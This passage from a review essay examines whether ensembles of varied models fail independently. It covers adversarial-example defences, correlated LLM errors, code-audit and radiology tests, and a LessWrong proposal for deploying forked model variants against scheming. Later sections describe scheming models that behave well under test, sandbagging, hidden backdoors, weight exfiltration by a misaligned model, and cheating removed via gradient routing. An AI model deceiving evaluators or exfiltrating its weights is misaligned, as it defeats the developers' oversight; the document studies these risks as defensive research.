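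Adversarial training also reduced the transfer of attacks between members, as long as some members were trained without it. On digits, transfer was lowest when two of the four members were adversarially trained, and on CIFAR-10 when three were. It rose again when all four were. This suggests that transfer depends on differences in how the members were trained as well as on how robust each one is.

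Training separate networks on altered data doesn't remove their shared weaknesses either. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) describes 15 classifiers for digit images, one trained on the original images and 14 on versions transformed in different ways. On average, 50% of the FGSM examples and 66% of the PGD examples built against the original classifier fooled the others.

Morphence has another weakness because it returns the answer of its most confident member. If nine members give the right answer with 90% confidence and one gives a wrong answer with 95%, Morphence returns the wrong answer, while a majority vote would return the right one. Amich and Eshete avoided voting because adversarially trained members are less accurate on ordinary images. *Morphence-2.0* (2022), a follow-up, changed how the system chooses a member and added out-of-distribution detection.

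Replacing the pool kept an attacker from reusing most successful inputs on digits, but not on CIFAR-10. The researchers ran SPSA against one pool and tested the successful examples on four later pools, where 13% still worked on digits and 79% on CIFAR-10. Each new pool has fresh noise and differently altered images, but it comes from the same base model and probably inherits many of the same weaknesses. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023), an independent test on malware detectors, found that inputs that had evaded Morphence once kept evading it, and suggested a lack of diversity among the members as one reason.

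### Spreading out the wrong answers

Morphence does little to control which weaknesses its members share. Other methods train the members together and penalise similarities between them. An early example is adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*.

ADP rewards members for giving their leftover probability to different wrong classes. Suppose three networks each give a photograph a 70% probability of showing a dog. One might divide the remaining 30% among car, frog and ship, another among plane, truck and cat, and the third among bird, deer and horse. This is meant to keep an attack that pushes one network towards "frog" from pushing the others the same way.

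To measure this variety, Pang and colleagues list each network's probabilities for the wrong classes and rescale the list to length one. They treat the lists as arrows and calculate the squared volume that the arrows span. It is 1 if no two networks favour the same wrong classes and 0 if two lists are identical. Training adds this reward:

α × entropy of the average prediction + β × log(squared volume)

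The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong classes. Without it, the networks could assign 100% probability to the right class, leaving none to spread across the wrong ones.

On CIFAR-10, the average error of the three networks rose from 8.5% to 9.5%, but the ensemble's error fell slightly, from 6.8% to 6.6%. General rewards for disagreement mostly harmed ensembles of larger classifiers, whereas ADP lets the networks agree on the right class. ADP also seemed to help against attacks. With ten steps of PGD at ε = 0.02, the ensemble classified 30.4% of the images correctly, compared with 6.6% for an ordinary ensemble.

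### Attacks fitted to each defence

This robustness did not hold up. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-evaluated thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, including ADP, and found ways around all of them using adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines these as attacks constructed after a defence is fully specified, so the attacker knows how the defence works and can look for a way past it.

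The papers that proposed the thirteen defences included adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues found these tests incomplete. No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adapting an attack to a defence can't be automated. A defence that survives a standard list of attacks may therefore still fail against one designed specifically for it.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend measuring a classifier's accuracy against the most successful attack for each image. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half of the images and a second fools it on the other half. Reported separately, each attack leaves an accuracy of 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image.

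*TRS* (2021) reports a later test of ADP with a stronger attack, using 50 steps of PGD instead of ten, in which most of the apparent protection disappeared. An ADP ensemble classified only 0.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at ε = 0.02. The two tests used separately trained ensembles, so other differences may have contributed to the drop.

### Training members on each other's weaknesses

The failure of ADP and similar methods led researchers to target shared weaknesses more directly. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) started from an earlier idea that classifiers rely partly on non-robust features. These are patterns in an image that predict its label well but can be destroyed or imitated by a small change. Networks trained separately on the same data tend to learn similar non-robust features, which would explain why attacks transfer between them.

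DVERGE brings out these features by making one image imitate another. Take a photograph of a dog, x, and a photograph of a ship, x_s. For member j, the method looks for an image z that stays within ε of the ship photograph but produces nearly the same values in one of the network's layers as the dog photograph does:

x′ⱼ = the z that minimises ‖fⱼ(z) − fⱼ(x)‖², with no pixel more than ε away from x_s

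Here fⱼ gives the output of the chosen layer. The result still looks like a ship to a person, but member j should classify it as a dog. If another member also classifies it as a dog, the two probably rely on the same fragile features.

One could reward the other members for getting a high loss on the label "dog". But this loss has no upper limit, so training could become unstable. Yang and colleagues instead train the others to recognise the ship. Member i minimises

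the sum, over all other members j, of member i's loss on x′ⱼ with the label "ship"

averaged over many pairs of images and different layers. Training goes like this:

1. Train each member on ordinary images, starting from different random weights.
2. Choose a layer at random for the next pass through the data.
3. For each batch of image pairs, make a set of imitations against every member.
4. Update each member on the imitations made against all the others, and repeat.

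Standard adversarial training trains a network on attacks against itself, which forces it to stop using fragile features. In DVERGE, a member can keep fragile features as long as the other members rely on different ones. These features help it classify ordinary images, so the ensemble loses little accuracy on them. DVERGE takes about as much computation as adversarial training.

The tests used ensembles of three, five or eight small networks on CIFAR-10. To measure transfer, the researchers picked 1,000 test images that all members classified correctly and attacked each member with 50 steps of PGD at ε = 0.03. In the DVERGE ensemble of three, 3% to 6% of the successful attacks also fooled another member, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. With GAL, which makes the members' gradients point in different directions, more than 80% transferred between two of the three networks.

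These rates aren't directly comparable with Morphence's, because the attacks on Morphence could change pixels by up to 0.3. The difference between DVERGE and ADP is more reliable, because Yang and colleagues used the same type of network and the same tests for both.

The DVERGE paper also tested whole ensembles against attacks made using substitute models. Each image had 30 adversarial versions, and an ensemble got credit for the image only if it classified all 30 correctly. DVERGE did better on this test than the other ensemble methods and improved as members were added.

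### Why low transfer is not enough

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that DVERGE remains quite weak against white-box attacks. An attacker who has every member's weights can look for a single change to the input that raises the loss of all of them, so the attack doesn't have to transfer from one member to the others.

Differences between the members' gradients don't rule out an attack on all of them, though the attacker needs a somewhat larger change. Suppose two members' gradients are equal in length and at right angles, so that a small step along one doesn't affect the other member's loss. A step of the same length along the diagonal between them raises both losses, each 71% as fast as a step aimed at that member alone. With five members whose gradients are all at right angles, the figure is 45%.

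Adding adversarial training to DVERGE gave higher accuracy on ordinary images and more resistance to transferred attacks than adversarial training alone, but less resistance to large white-box attacks. Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker resistance to the networks' limited capacity, because learning varied fragile features leaves less room for robust ones.

*TRS* adds a second condition, smoothness, which means that a network's gradient changes slowly as the image changes. If two smooth networks have different gradients at a photograph, their gradients also differ nearby. Without smoothness, two networks with unrelated gradients at the photograph may have very similar ones a short distance away, and an attack can then fool both.

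The paper proves a limit on the probability that an attack transfers when it aims for a particular wrong label:

probability ≤ (L₁ + L₂) / (ℓ − εB[1 + √((1 + S)/2)] − βε²)

L₁ and L₂ are the two networks' average losses on ordinary images, and ℓ is the lowest loss either network assigns to the wrong label on any of these images. ε is the maximum overall size of the change, B is the maximum length of a gradient, S is the highest cosine similarity between the networks' gradients, and β is the fastest rate at which a gradient can change. The limit applies only if the denominator is positive.

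Suppose both average losses are 0.1, ℓ is 5, εB is 1 and βε² is 0.5. The limit is 8.0% with identical gradients (S = 1) and 7.2% with gradients at right angles (S = 0), so decorrelating the gradients lowers it only slightly. If the gradients can change five times as fast, the limit is 25% even at right angles. Real networks may not closely match these worst-case assumptions, so the formula is better for showing which properties matter than for predicting transfer rates.

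For each pair of members, TRS therefore adds two penalties during training:

- The absolute cosine similarity between their gradients. Without the absolute value, the best solution would be opposite gradients, which would make the members contradict each other.
- The greatest combined length of their gradients anywhere within a small distance of the training image. Keeping gradients short also tends to make a network smoother.

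The next table shows accuracy under PGD. The ADP figures in the first column come from Pang and colleagues' ten-step test, and all other figures come from the 50-step tests in *TRS*.

| Images and ε | ADP, first test | ADP, retest | Decorrelated gradients only | DVERGE | TRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.10 | 82.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 69.2% | 93.0% |
| Digits, 0.15 | 41.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 28.8% | 85.1% |
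| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48.4% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 37.1% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.02 | 30.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 10.5% | 15.1% |

Decorrelating the gradients without smoothing gave no protection under stronger attack. The same ensemble kept 56.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against one-step FGSM at ε = 0.02, so testing with only that weak attack would have made it look robust.

TRS was much better than DVERGE on digits but only slightly better in the hardest CIFAR-10 test, where it still failed on about 85% of the images even with ε below the usual 0.03. Smoothing also makes a single network harder to attack, and these figures don't show how much of the gain comes from smoothing rather than from differences between the members.

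### Noise in one part of a forecasting model

*MorphStrata* (Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) returns to making the members from one base model. It applies a version of Morphence to transformers that forecast temperature, electricity load and household energy use. Each member gets noise in only one type of component, such as the attention layers or the output layer. All members then undergo adversarial training, and the system averages the forecasts of a random selection of them.

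On household energy use, the strongest multi-step attack raised the undefended model's typical error to 3.865, while the ensemble's stayed at 0.079. The undefended model had no adversarial training, so this difference is weak evidence about the effect of diversity. A fairer comparison is with members that had noise in all their weights. Noise in one component worked better than this on household energy use, about equally well on electricity load, and worse on temperature under two of the three attacks.

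Household energy use was also the only dataset where noise in one component consistently left the members' weights further apart. Bhardwaj and colleagues see this as a sign that greater distance improves the defence, but three datasets are little evidence for that. Making and training the ensembles took 6 to 91 times as much computation as training the base model. The researchers leave the effect of weight diversity under adaptive attacks to future work.

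DVERGE achieved its low transfer rates with members that had different starting weights, not with variants of one base model. Yang and colleagues note that the method can start from any networks trained on ordinary images, so one could apply it to fine-tuned variants, but their experiments don't show whether it would reduce shared weaknesses as much. Language models tuned from one public base may also inherit its weaknesses, so developers should measure how often the variants fail together before relying on them as independent safeguards.

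## Variants of one model compared with models from different developers

A developer can combine language models from different companies instead of deriving every ensemble member from one base model. These models usually share no weights, and they differ in architecture, tuning and at least some of their training data. The measured benefit for language models is often small, even though a smaller change, using separate pretraining runs with different seeds, improved ensembles of reward models.

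### How often models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the published answers of several hundred models on two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they calculated how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both err | Expected from random wrong answers |
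|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM (Stanford University) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Random agreement is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. All model pairs on that leaderboard and 97.5% of those on HELM agreed more often than they would at random, though part of the excess comes from wrong options that any model would tend to pick.

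Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each shared trait raises agreement between two models. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raises it by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture by 7.6. Two models of average accuracy agree on about 40% of their joint errors if they share neither trait, and on about 54% if they share both. On HELM, where many models are proprietary and the architecture is often unknown, sharing a developer raises agreement by only 2.2 points.

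On HELM, agreement rises by 13.5 points if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, which is six times the effect of a common developer. On Hugging Face, the same change adds 5 points. More accurate models don't necessarily have more shared failures in total, because they make fewer errors. Their remaining errors may also be on questions with an especially tempting wrong option, or on questions where the answer key is wrong and both models are right.

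Individual pairs can differ greatly from these averages. Two of Meta's models, Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, which is unsurprising because the first adds vision to an existing text model. But Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed on more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between these two models. Pairing them because they came from different companies would have brought almost no benefit.

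Shared errors also make one model less reliable at checking another. When Kim and colleagues graded models against a judge model's answers instead of the answer key, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The overstatement was often larger for models from the judge's own developer.

In a third test, 20 models from five companies rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models' deviations from human ratings correlated at about 0.65 across companies, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. This figure probably overstates how closely the models' errors are related, since one odd human rating shifts every model's measured error in the same direction. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants.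 About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the decisions were independent. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that allows for this:

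similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies as the models being compared would agree if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. The measure is 0 if the compared models agree only this often and 1 if they always agree.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42. Two models with 95% accuracy have an expected agreement of 90.3%. If they agree on 94%, their similarity is 0.38, which is lower than the first pair's even though they agree more often.

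CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to each option. If one model gives two options 60% and 40% and the other gives them 50% each, answers drawn from the two models match half the time, so CAPA counts half an agreement. Comparing only the models' top choices would count either full agreement or none.

Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They used a different measure, CAPA, so the trend doesn't depend on a single measure. However, CAPA's assumption about wrong answers makes it overstate similarity when one wrong option is especially plausible, because any two models will seem related if both choose it.

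### Three models on radiology questions

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested ensembles on RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist marked the wrong options that could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement, and choosing one counts as a high-risk error. Each ensemble took a majority vote among its three members. The table shows the results when the models saw only the question and its options.

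| Ensemble members | Accuracy | High-risk errors | All three gave the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, 14B and 32B | 80.0% | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3 32B, Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 86.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 675B, DeepSeek-R1 | 85.5% | 7.5% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Large 3 675B | 80.0% | 9.5% | about 4.5% |

(The last figure follows from the average that Wind and colleagues report for the four ensembles.)

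If three models each err on a quarter of four-option questions, independently and at random, they will all choose the same wrong option on about 0.17% of all questions, or less than one in 200. The three Qwen models all chose the same wrong option on 15 questions, and the three large models from different developers on 14. The large models were more accurate, so these unanimous mistakes made up about half of their ensemble's errors, compared with three eighths for Qwen.

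The second ensemble looks better, with nine unanimous mistakes and about half as many high-risk errors as the Qwen group. But it replaced two smaller Qwen models with models close in size to the largest one, so its members were probably stronger as well as more varied. The Qwen models also aren't strictly variants of one base model, because networks of different sizes can't start from the same weights. The comparison therefore shows only the benefit of mixing models from different developers instead of using one developer's family, and only roughly, because it used just 200 questions.

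A shared source of information can also make models from different developers fail together. In another test, every model received the same passages from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. The three large models' voting accuracy rose to 87.0%, but their unanimous mistakes rose from 14 questions to 18. The Qwen group's unanimous mistakes fell from 15 to 11. These changes are small, but they are evidence against the idea that mixing developers reliably prevents shared failures.

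Many high-risk errors fell on the same few questions. Wind and colleagues tested 34 models from six developers, and on 15 of the questions more than half of the models made a high-risk error. On the worst question all 34 were wrong, 33 of them in a way the radiologist had marked as high-risk, so no choice of models from this panel could have helped. By contrast, a short explanation written by a clinician cut the average rate of high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. The clinician knew the right answer when writing it, so this reduction is an upper limit on what better information can achieve.

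The high-risk labels are uncertain, since a second radiologist agreed with the first on only about 60% of the options. The count of unanimous mistakes doesn't depend on those labels, and neither does the finding that the ensembles were on average slightly less accurate than their best member.

### Predicting shared failures from ordinary writing

Shared errors are hard to predict from who developed the models, so it would be useful to predict them from how the models behave. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether models that write similarly also share errors. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, then measured how well the responses of pairs of models compress together.

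Compression programs save space by exploiting patterns, so two texts with common patterns take up less space together than separately. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined, the normalised compression distance is

[C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Suppose two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and to 150 bytes together. Their distance is (150 − 100)/120, or 0.42. If they shared no patterns, they would compress to 220 bytes together and their distance would be 1.

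Two texts can have a low distance just because they use the same characters at similar rates. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of every response, which keeps character frequencies but destroys their order, and measured the distances again. They kept only the part of the original distance that the distance between the shuffled texts did not predict.

Each model answered the questions of ten benchmarks five times. For each pair of models, the measure of shared failure is how often both gave the same wrong answer, among all combinations of their answers with at least one wrong. The correction for chance uses the same formula as CAPA, but estimates chance from the other 36 models' wrong answers to the same questions. This keeps two models from looking related just because they chose a wrong option that most models choose.

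Models that wrote less alike shared fewer failures. The corrected rate of shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, so even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance. After Tieman and Markou controlled for the models' accuracy and for similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between distance and shared failure was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the interval was entirely below zero on only four. Similarity of meaning, measured by comparing numerical representations of the responses, barely predicted shared failure by itself.

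A correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks that remains after the controls, so the measure would often pick the wrong pair. The result also depends on the analysis. Before the correction with shuffled texts, greater distance went with slightly more shared failure. Without the control for meaning, the correlation was about −0.14 when the researchers adjusted for accuracy by rank but only −0.03 when they adjusted for it linearly. They have good reasons for correcting with shuffled texts and adjusting by rank, since frequencies are a poor guide to how a text is organised and accuracy doesn't affect shared failure linearly. Still, a test on new models with the analysis fixed in advance would be more convincing. Tieman and Markou also haven't tested whether ensembles of distant models make fewer mistakes.

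### Several models or several attempts by one

Running one model several times is a simple alternative to mixing models. In *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) compared the two approaches for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They tested 24 ensembles on 20 datasets. Four ran a single model three times, and the other 20 combined models that differed in architecture, size or tuning, such as versions tuned to answer directly and versions tuned to reason first. Each ensemble returned the answer with the highest confidence, which the researchers measured in 34 ways.

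All these kinds of ensemble could beat their best member, but a confidence measure that worked for one ensemble or dataset often failed for another. No source of variety was clearly best, and none failed completely. Smith and Ferrie suggest starting with repeated runs of a strong model.

This is weaker evidence against mixing models than it seems. Choosing by confidence works only if the members' confidence is comparable, as it is for three runs of one model. Otherwise an overconfident member can override a correct one, as in Morphence. The members may have made quite different mistakes, even though choosing by confidence did not turn those differences into better performance. Smith and Ferrie measured the gain in performance, not how often the members failed together.

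Rosales and Miret instead compared their trios of models with one model that answered three readings of the same question. A language model wrote the readings, and a majority vote chose the final answer. For the GPT models, this vote was on average 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the best single reading, a smaller loss than the 3.7 points for a vote among different models. For the Llama models, it was 11.1 points more accurate than the best single reading.

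The Llama result can't come from a plain vote. On one dataset, Llama 2 answered 9.1%, 6.6% and 8.1% of the questions correctly with the three readings, but the reported score for its vote was 53.8%. A plain vote can't choose an answer that none of the readings produced, so it could have scored at most 23.8%, the sum of the three scores. The reported scores may reflect how the researchers extracted a yes or no from the text.

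The GPT results are more plausible, but rewording a question can lower scores as well as raise them. On the BoolQ dataset, GPT-4 scored 80.4% when asked directly and 77.9% when it voted over its answers to reworded versions of the question. On PubMedQA, voting raised its score from 68.5% to 81.8%. Each trio of models came from a single developer, so the study provides little evidence about combining models from different developers.

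### Three code audits with little in common

A test from November 2026 seems to contradict the evidence for shared errors. The security firm Echo had three models search three open-source packages for vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Together they flagged 121 distinct potential issues. Only one of these was flagged by all three models, 20 were flagged by two, and each of the other 100 was flagged by just one.

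That is a good reason to use several models when looking for flaws. Each model flagged about 48 issues on average, and a reviewer who reads every model's list sees two and a half times as many. How the lists are combined matters, because a majority vote would have kept only 21 issues.

However, the list of findings doesn't measure the models' errors, which can be false alarms or missed flaws. Echo ran automated tests on 55 of the findings rated most severe, and 42 passed, but some of these may be duplicates and the packages' maintainers had not confirmed them. False alarms with no common cause rarely coincide, so they reduce the overlap without helping to find flaws.

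The list doesn't include flaws that all three models missed. Suppose that every flagged issue is real and each model found 48. If the packages contain 288 real issues and the models find them independently, we would expect about one issue to be found by all three models, 20 by exactly two, and 100 by only one. These numbers almost exactly match what Echo saw, and in this case all three models would have missed 167 issues.

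Suppose the packages contain 588 real issues. Independent searches would produce only about 11 issues found by exactly two models. Echo's data has 20, which would mean that the models tend to find the same issues and miss the same ones. Nobody knows how many real issues the packages contain, so the small overlap is compatible with either case.

Each model also ran only once. A large codebase offers many places to look, so a second run of the same model might have searched different parts and produced a very different list. Without repeat runs, we can't tell how much of the difference between the lists comes from having three developers. Running each model several times on code with planted flaws would separate variation between runs from differences between developers, and would also allow a count of the flaws that all the models missed.

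### What a different developer changes

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, examines a related case, in which one model writes software and another checks it. For a given task, let b be the probability that the first model introduces a certain kind of flaw, and t the probability that the second fails to notice it. If chance alone decides the rest, the probability that a flaw escapes both is

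average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Suppose each model fails on 2% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and half of the tasks are hard. Each model fails on 21% of tasks overall, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 4.4% of tasks. The actual joint failure rate is the average of 0.04% on easy tasks and 16% on hard ones, which is 8.0%. Joint failures are almost twice as common as expected, even if the two models have no training in common, because the same tasks are hard for both.

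Shared training can raise the covariance further, and using a model from a second company removes only part of this effect. According to Ghanem, changing developers mainly changes the training and tuning procedure, and often the base model. The pretraining data usually still overlap, since developers draw on much of the same public text and code. A company may also have fine-tuned another company's model, and the user may give both models the same prompts, tools and retrieved documents. Checks that work differently, such as formal proofs or programs that analyse code by fixed rules, can avoid some of these shared weaknesses for the kinds of flaw they cover.

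Sharing a developer is therefore evidence that two models will fail together, but having different developers is weaker evidence that they will fail independently. The Llama pair shows how alike two models from one line can be, and the pair from Google and Writer shows that models from different companies can also behave almost identically. None of these studies compared the shared failures of several fine-tuned variants of one base model with those of equally accurate models from different developers, so it remains uncertain how much an ensemble gains from using different base models.

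Ghanem proposes measuring independence for each pair of models instead of inferring it from who made them. In the test, one model checks the other's work. The test divides the checker's miss rate on the other model's flaws by its miss rate on flaws from an unrelated source. If the checker misses 30% of the other model's flaws and 20% of the unrelated ones, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. Ghanem's article is conceptual and reports no measurements, but a developer could run the test before relying on a second model from any company.

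## The proposal to fork one base model for safer deployment

A language model can be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. The hardest kind of misalignment to detect is scheming, in which a model behaves well during tests so that it can act on its own goals later. Copies of one model have the same goals, so probably either all of them scheme or none do.

*The Case for Mixed Deployment*, which Cleo posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, proposes deploying several different models so that they are less likely to scheme all at once. It favours methods that work after pretraining, so that developers can fork one base model and align each copy differently without extra pretraining runs. It also recommends investing in methods that are somewhat less reliable than the best one, as long as they fail in different circumstances.

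### When variety lowers the risk

A later version of the proposal, from February 2026, includes a simple model of the risk of catastrophe:

risk = p·c(1 − ε)^η + (1 − p)·c·ε^η

- p is the probability that the shared training produces a base model that schemes.
- ε is the probability that a variant turns out the opposite of the base, for better or worse. Each variant does so independently.
- c is the probability of a catastrophe if every variant schemes.
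- η sets how the danger grows with the share of variants that scheme. If half of them scheme, the danger is an eighth of its maximum with η = 3, half with η = 1, and 71% with η = 0.5.

If the base schemes, a large set of variants contains a share 1 − ε of schemers. If it doesn't, the share is ε. The formula weights the danger in these two cases by their probabilities. The table uses p = 0.1, c = 0.5 and η = 3:

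| ε | Risk from a bad base | Risk from a good base | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 0.4 | 1.1% | 2.9% | 4.0% |

The total risk is lowest at ε = 0.25. More variety produces too many bad variants of a base that is probably good. At ε = 0.5, the risk is 6.25%, higher than with identical copies. With η = 1, even ε = 0.25 raises the risk from 5% to 15%.

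The best amount of variety also depends on how trustworthy the base model is. If p is only 0.01 and η is still 3, the best ε is about 0.09, which lowers the risk from 0.50% to 0.41%. An ε of 0.25 would nearly double the original risk, to 0.98%.

These figures assume a very large number of variants. With only a few, chance can make most of them bad even if the base is good. With five variants and the table's other assumptions, the risk is 4.7% at ε = 0.25, and the lowest achievable risk is about 4.2%, at ε of roughly 0.15. With two variants at ε = 0.25, the risk is 8.0%, so a developer who forks a base only once could easily increase the risk.

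According to the proposal, variety always raises the risk when η is below 1. In the model, this is true only if p is at most one half. With p = 0.9 and η = 0.5, the risk starts at 0.90c when ε = 0, rises slightly, drops below 0.90c once ε exceeds about 0.05, and reaches 0.71c at ε = 0.5. It falls because there are more bad variants to turn good than good ones to turn bad. This exception matters little in practice, since few developers would knowingly deploy variants of a base that is 90% likely to scheme.

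A more serious weakness is that the model uses the same ε for repairing variants of a bad base and spoiling variants of a good one, though an alignment method might do one more often than the other. If late training repairs 25% of variants from a bad base and spoils 5% from a good one, the risk in the first example falls to 2.1%. If the rates are swapped, the risk is 5.0%, the same as with identical copies.

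Failures that all variants share also limit the benefit. The 2025 post gives an example with ten types of model. There is a 20% chance that all of them scheme and a 20% chance that none do. In the remaining 60% of cases, the most trusted type has a 10% chance of scheming and each of the others has a 20% chance, independently. If danger grows with the fifth power of the share of schemers, deploying only the trusted type carries a 26% risk, and the best mix carries about 20%. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the case in which every type schemes, which no mix of these models can reduce.

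### Whether one good variant is enough

The case for variety depends mainly on whether η is above 1. *The Case for Mixed Deployment* predicts that it is, because a few honest models could prevent a catastrophe even if most of the others scheme. For example, an honest variant could point out a backdoor hidden in code, or reveal the models' true capabilities when others deliberately underperform on tests.

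On the other hand, a single scheming variant could copy its weights to an outside server, leak secrets or corrupt the data for future models. A reply to the post considers the first threat. Suppose there is a 50% chance that all of a developer's models are misaligned and, if they are, a 30% chance that they manage to copy their weights out. The overall risk is then 15%. A deployment in which a misaligned model certainly takes half of the actions is safer only if its risk is below 15%. The commenter doubts that halving a model's opportunities would reduce its chance of success by much, so the aligned half would have to make the theft harder.

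The answer may therefore depend on the threat. Using a variety of models is better against sabotage that needs many models to cooperate, while using only the most trusted model is better against a theft that needs to succeed only once. Neither the post nor the reply includes measurements of η.

### Different constitutions and training objectives

A constitution is a written set of principles for a model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model judges responses by these principles and replaces some or all of the human raters. The proposal is to write several constitutions that describe different characters. Some characters would care most about avoiding harm, others about honesty or helpfulness.

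The proposal requires that the variants not all turn out misaligned under the same circumstances. Different constitutions would presumably make them behave differently, but a model could adopt a new character on the surface while keeping its earlier goals.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gives some reason for this worry. It compared models trained to speak as a character, such as Ada Lovelace, with models that had become misaligned through training on harmful examples. Both kinds had the same base model and number of training examples. The misaligned models defended their claims more often when challenged and kept to them more consistently in new situations, so fine-tuning on a character may change a model less deeply than training on harmful examples does. But the training used only about 4,000 to 7,000 examples, and the study did not compare constitutions.

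Variants could also differ in what their training rewards. Some would be scored only on their final outputs, and others also on their written reasoning or internal activations. Scoring the reasoning might reveal that a model has learned to give harmless answers for bad reasons, which scoring the answers alone would not.

The nearest evidence concerns a different objective, consistency training, which teaches a model to respond similarly to related inputs. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports 602 runs on seven models with several kinds of deliberately induced misalignment. The training could either reduce or worsen misalignment, and the standard deviation of its effects was often larger than their average. Such variation would serve the proposal's purpose if the base model were bad, but it could also create bad variants of a good base model. The results also provide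 little evidence about whether variants trained from one base with different objectives would fail independently, because the runs differed in their base models and initial misalignment.

### Confining what a model learns to removable parts

Gradient routing controls which weights each piece of training data can change. Ordinary training lets every example update all trainable weights. With gradient routing, developers can send the updates from chosen examples to a separate module, then later remove it and much of what it has learned. Under the proposal, developers would train one network in several environments, give each environment its own module, and make variants by removing different modules. If the network learned to scheme in one environment, the variants without that environment's module might be safe.

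In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used this idea to control what a model knows. They added small modules to a network's shared core and gave each module one subject. Examples from that subject always updated its module, but updated the core only part of the time. The aim was to use a single training run to match separate models, each pretrained without certain subjects.

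In the first test, a small network learned to write children's stories, with four of 48 topics assigned to modules. The researchers measured performance by the compute ratio, which is the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would have given the same loss. On topics whose modules were switched on, the ratio was 0.95, compared with 0.96 for separately trained models. For one removed topic it was 0.61, compared with 0.65. (It doesn't fall to zero because general knowledge of language helps with any story.)

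They then trained models with up to five billion weights on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The modular models closely matched the separately trained ones at every size, and producing five versions this way took a fifth of the computation needed to train them separately. The four modules allow 16 combinations, and switching on all four left performance roughly unchanged.

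The variants know different things, but they share every weight in the core, so a harmful tendency learned from general text would probably remain in all 16. Roland and colleagues tested for knowledge but not for misalignment, and they don't know whether later instruction tuning or RLHF would preserve the separation.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied routing to bad behaviour directly. Their method, GRAFT, works on a finished base model:

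1. Freeze the base and add two adapters, called retain and forget.
2. Let the model attempt tasks with both adapters on, while an imperfect monitor flags some of the attempts that cheat.
3. Use the flagged attempts to update only the forget adapter, and all other attempts to update both.
4. Meanwhile, train the retain adapter alone on similar tasks that leave no opportunity to cheat.
5. Remove the forget adapter after training.

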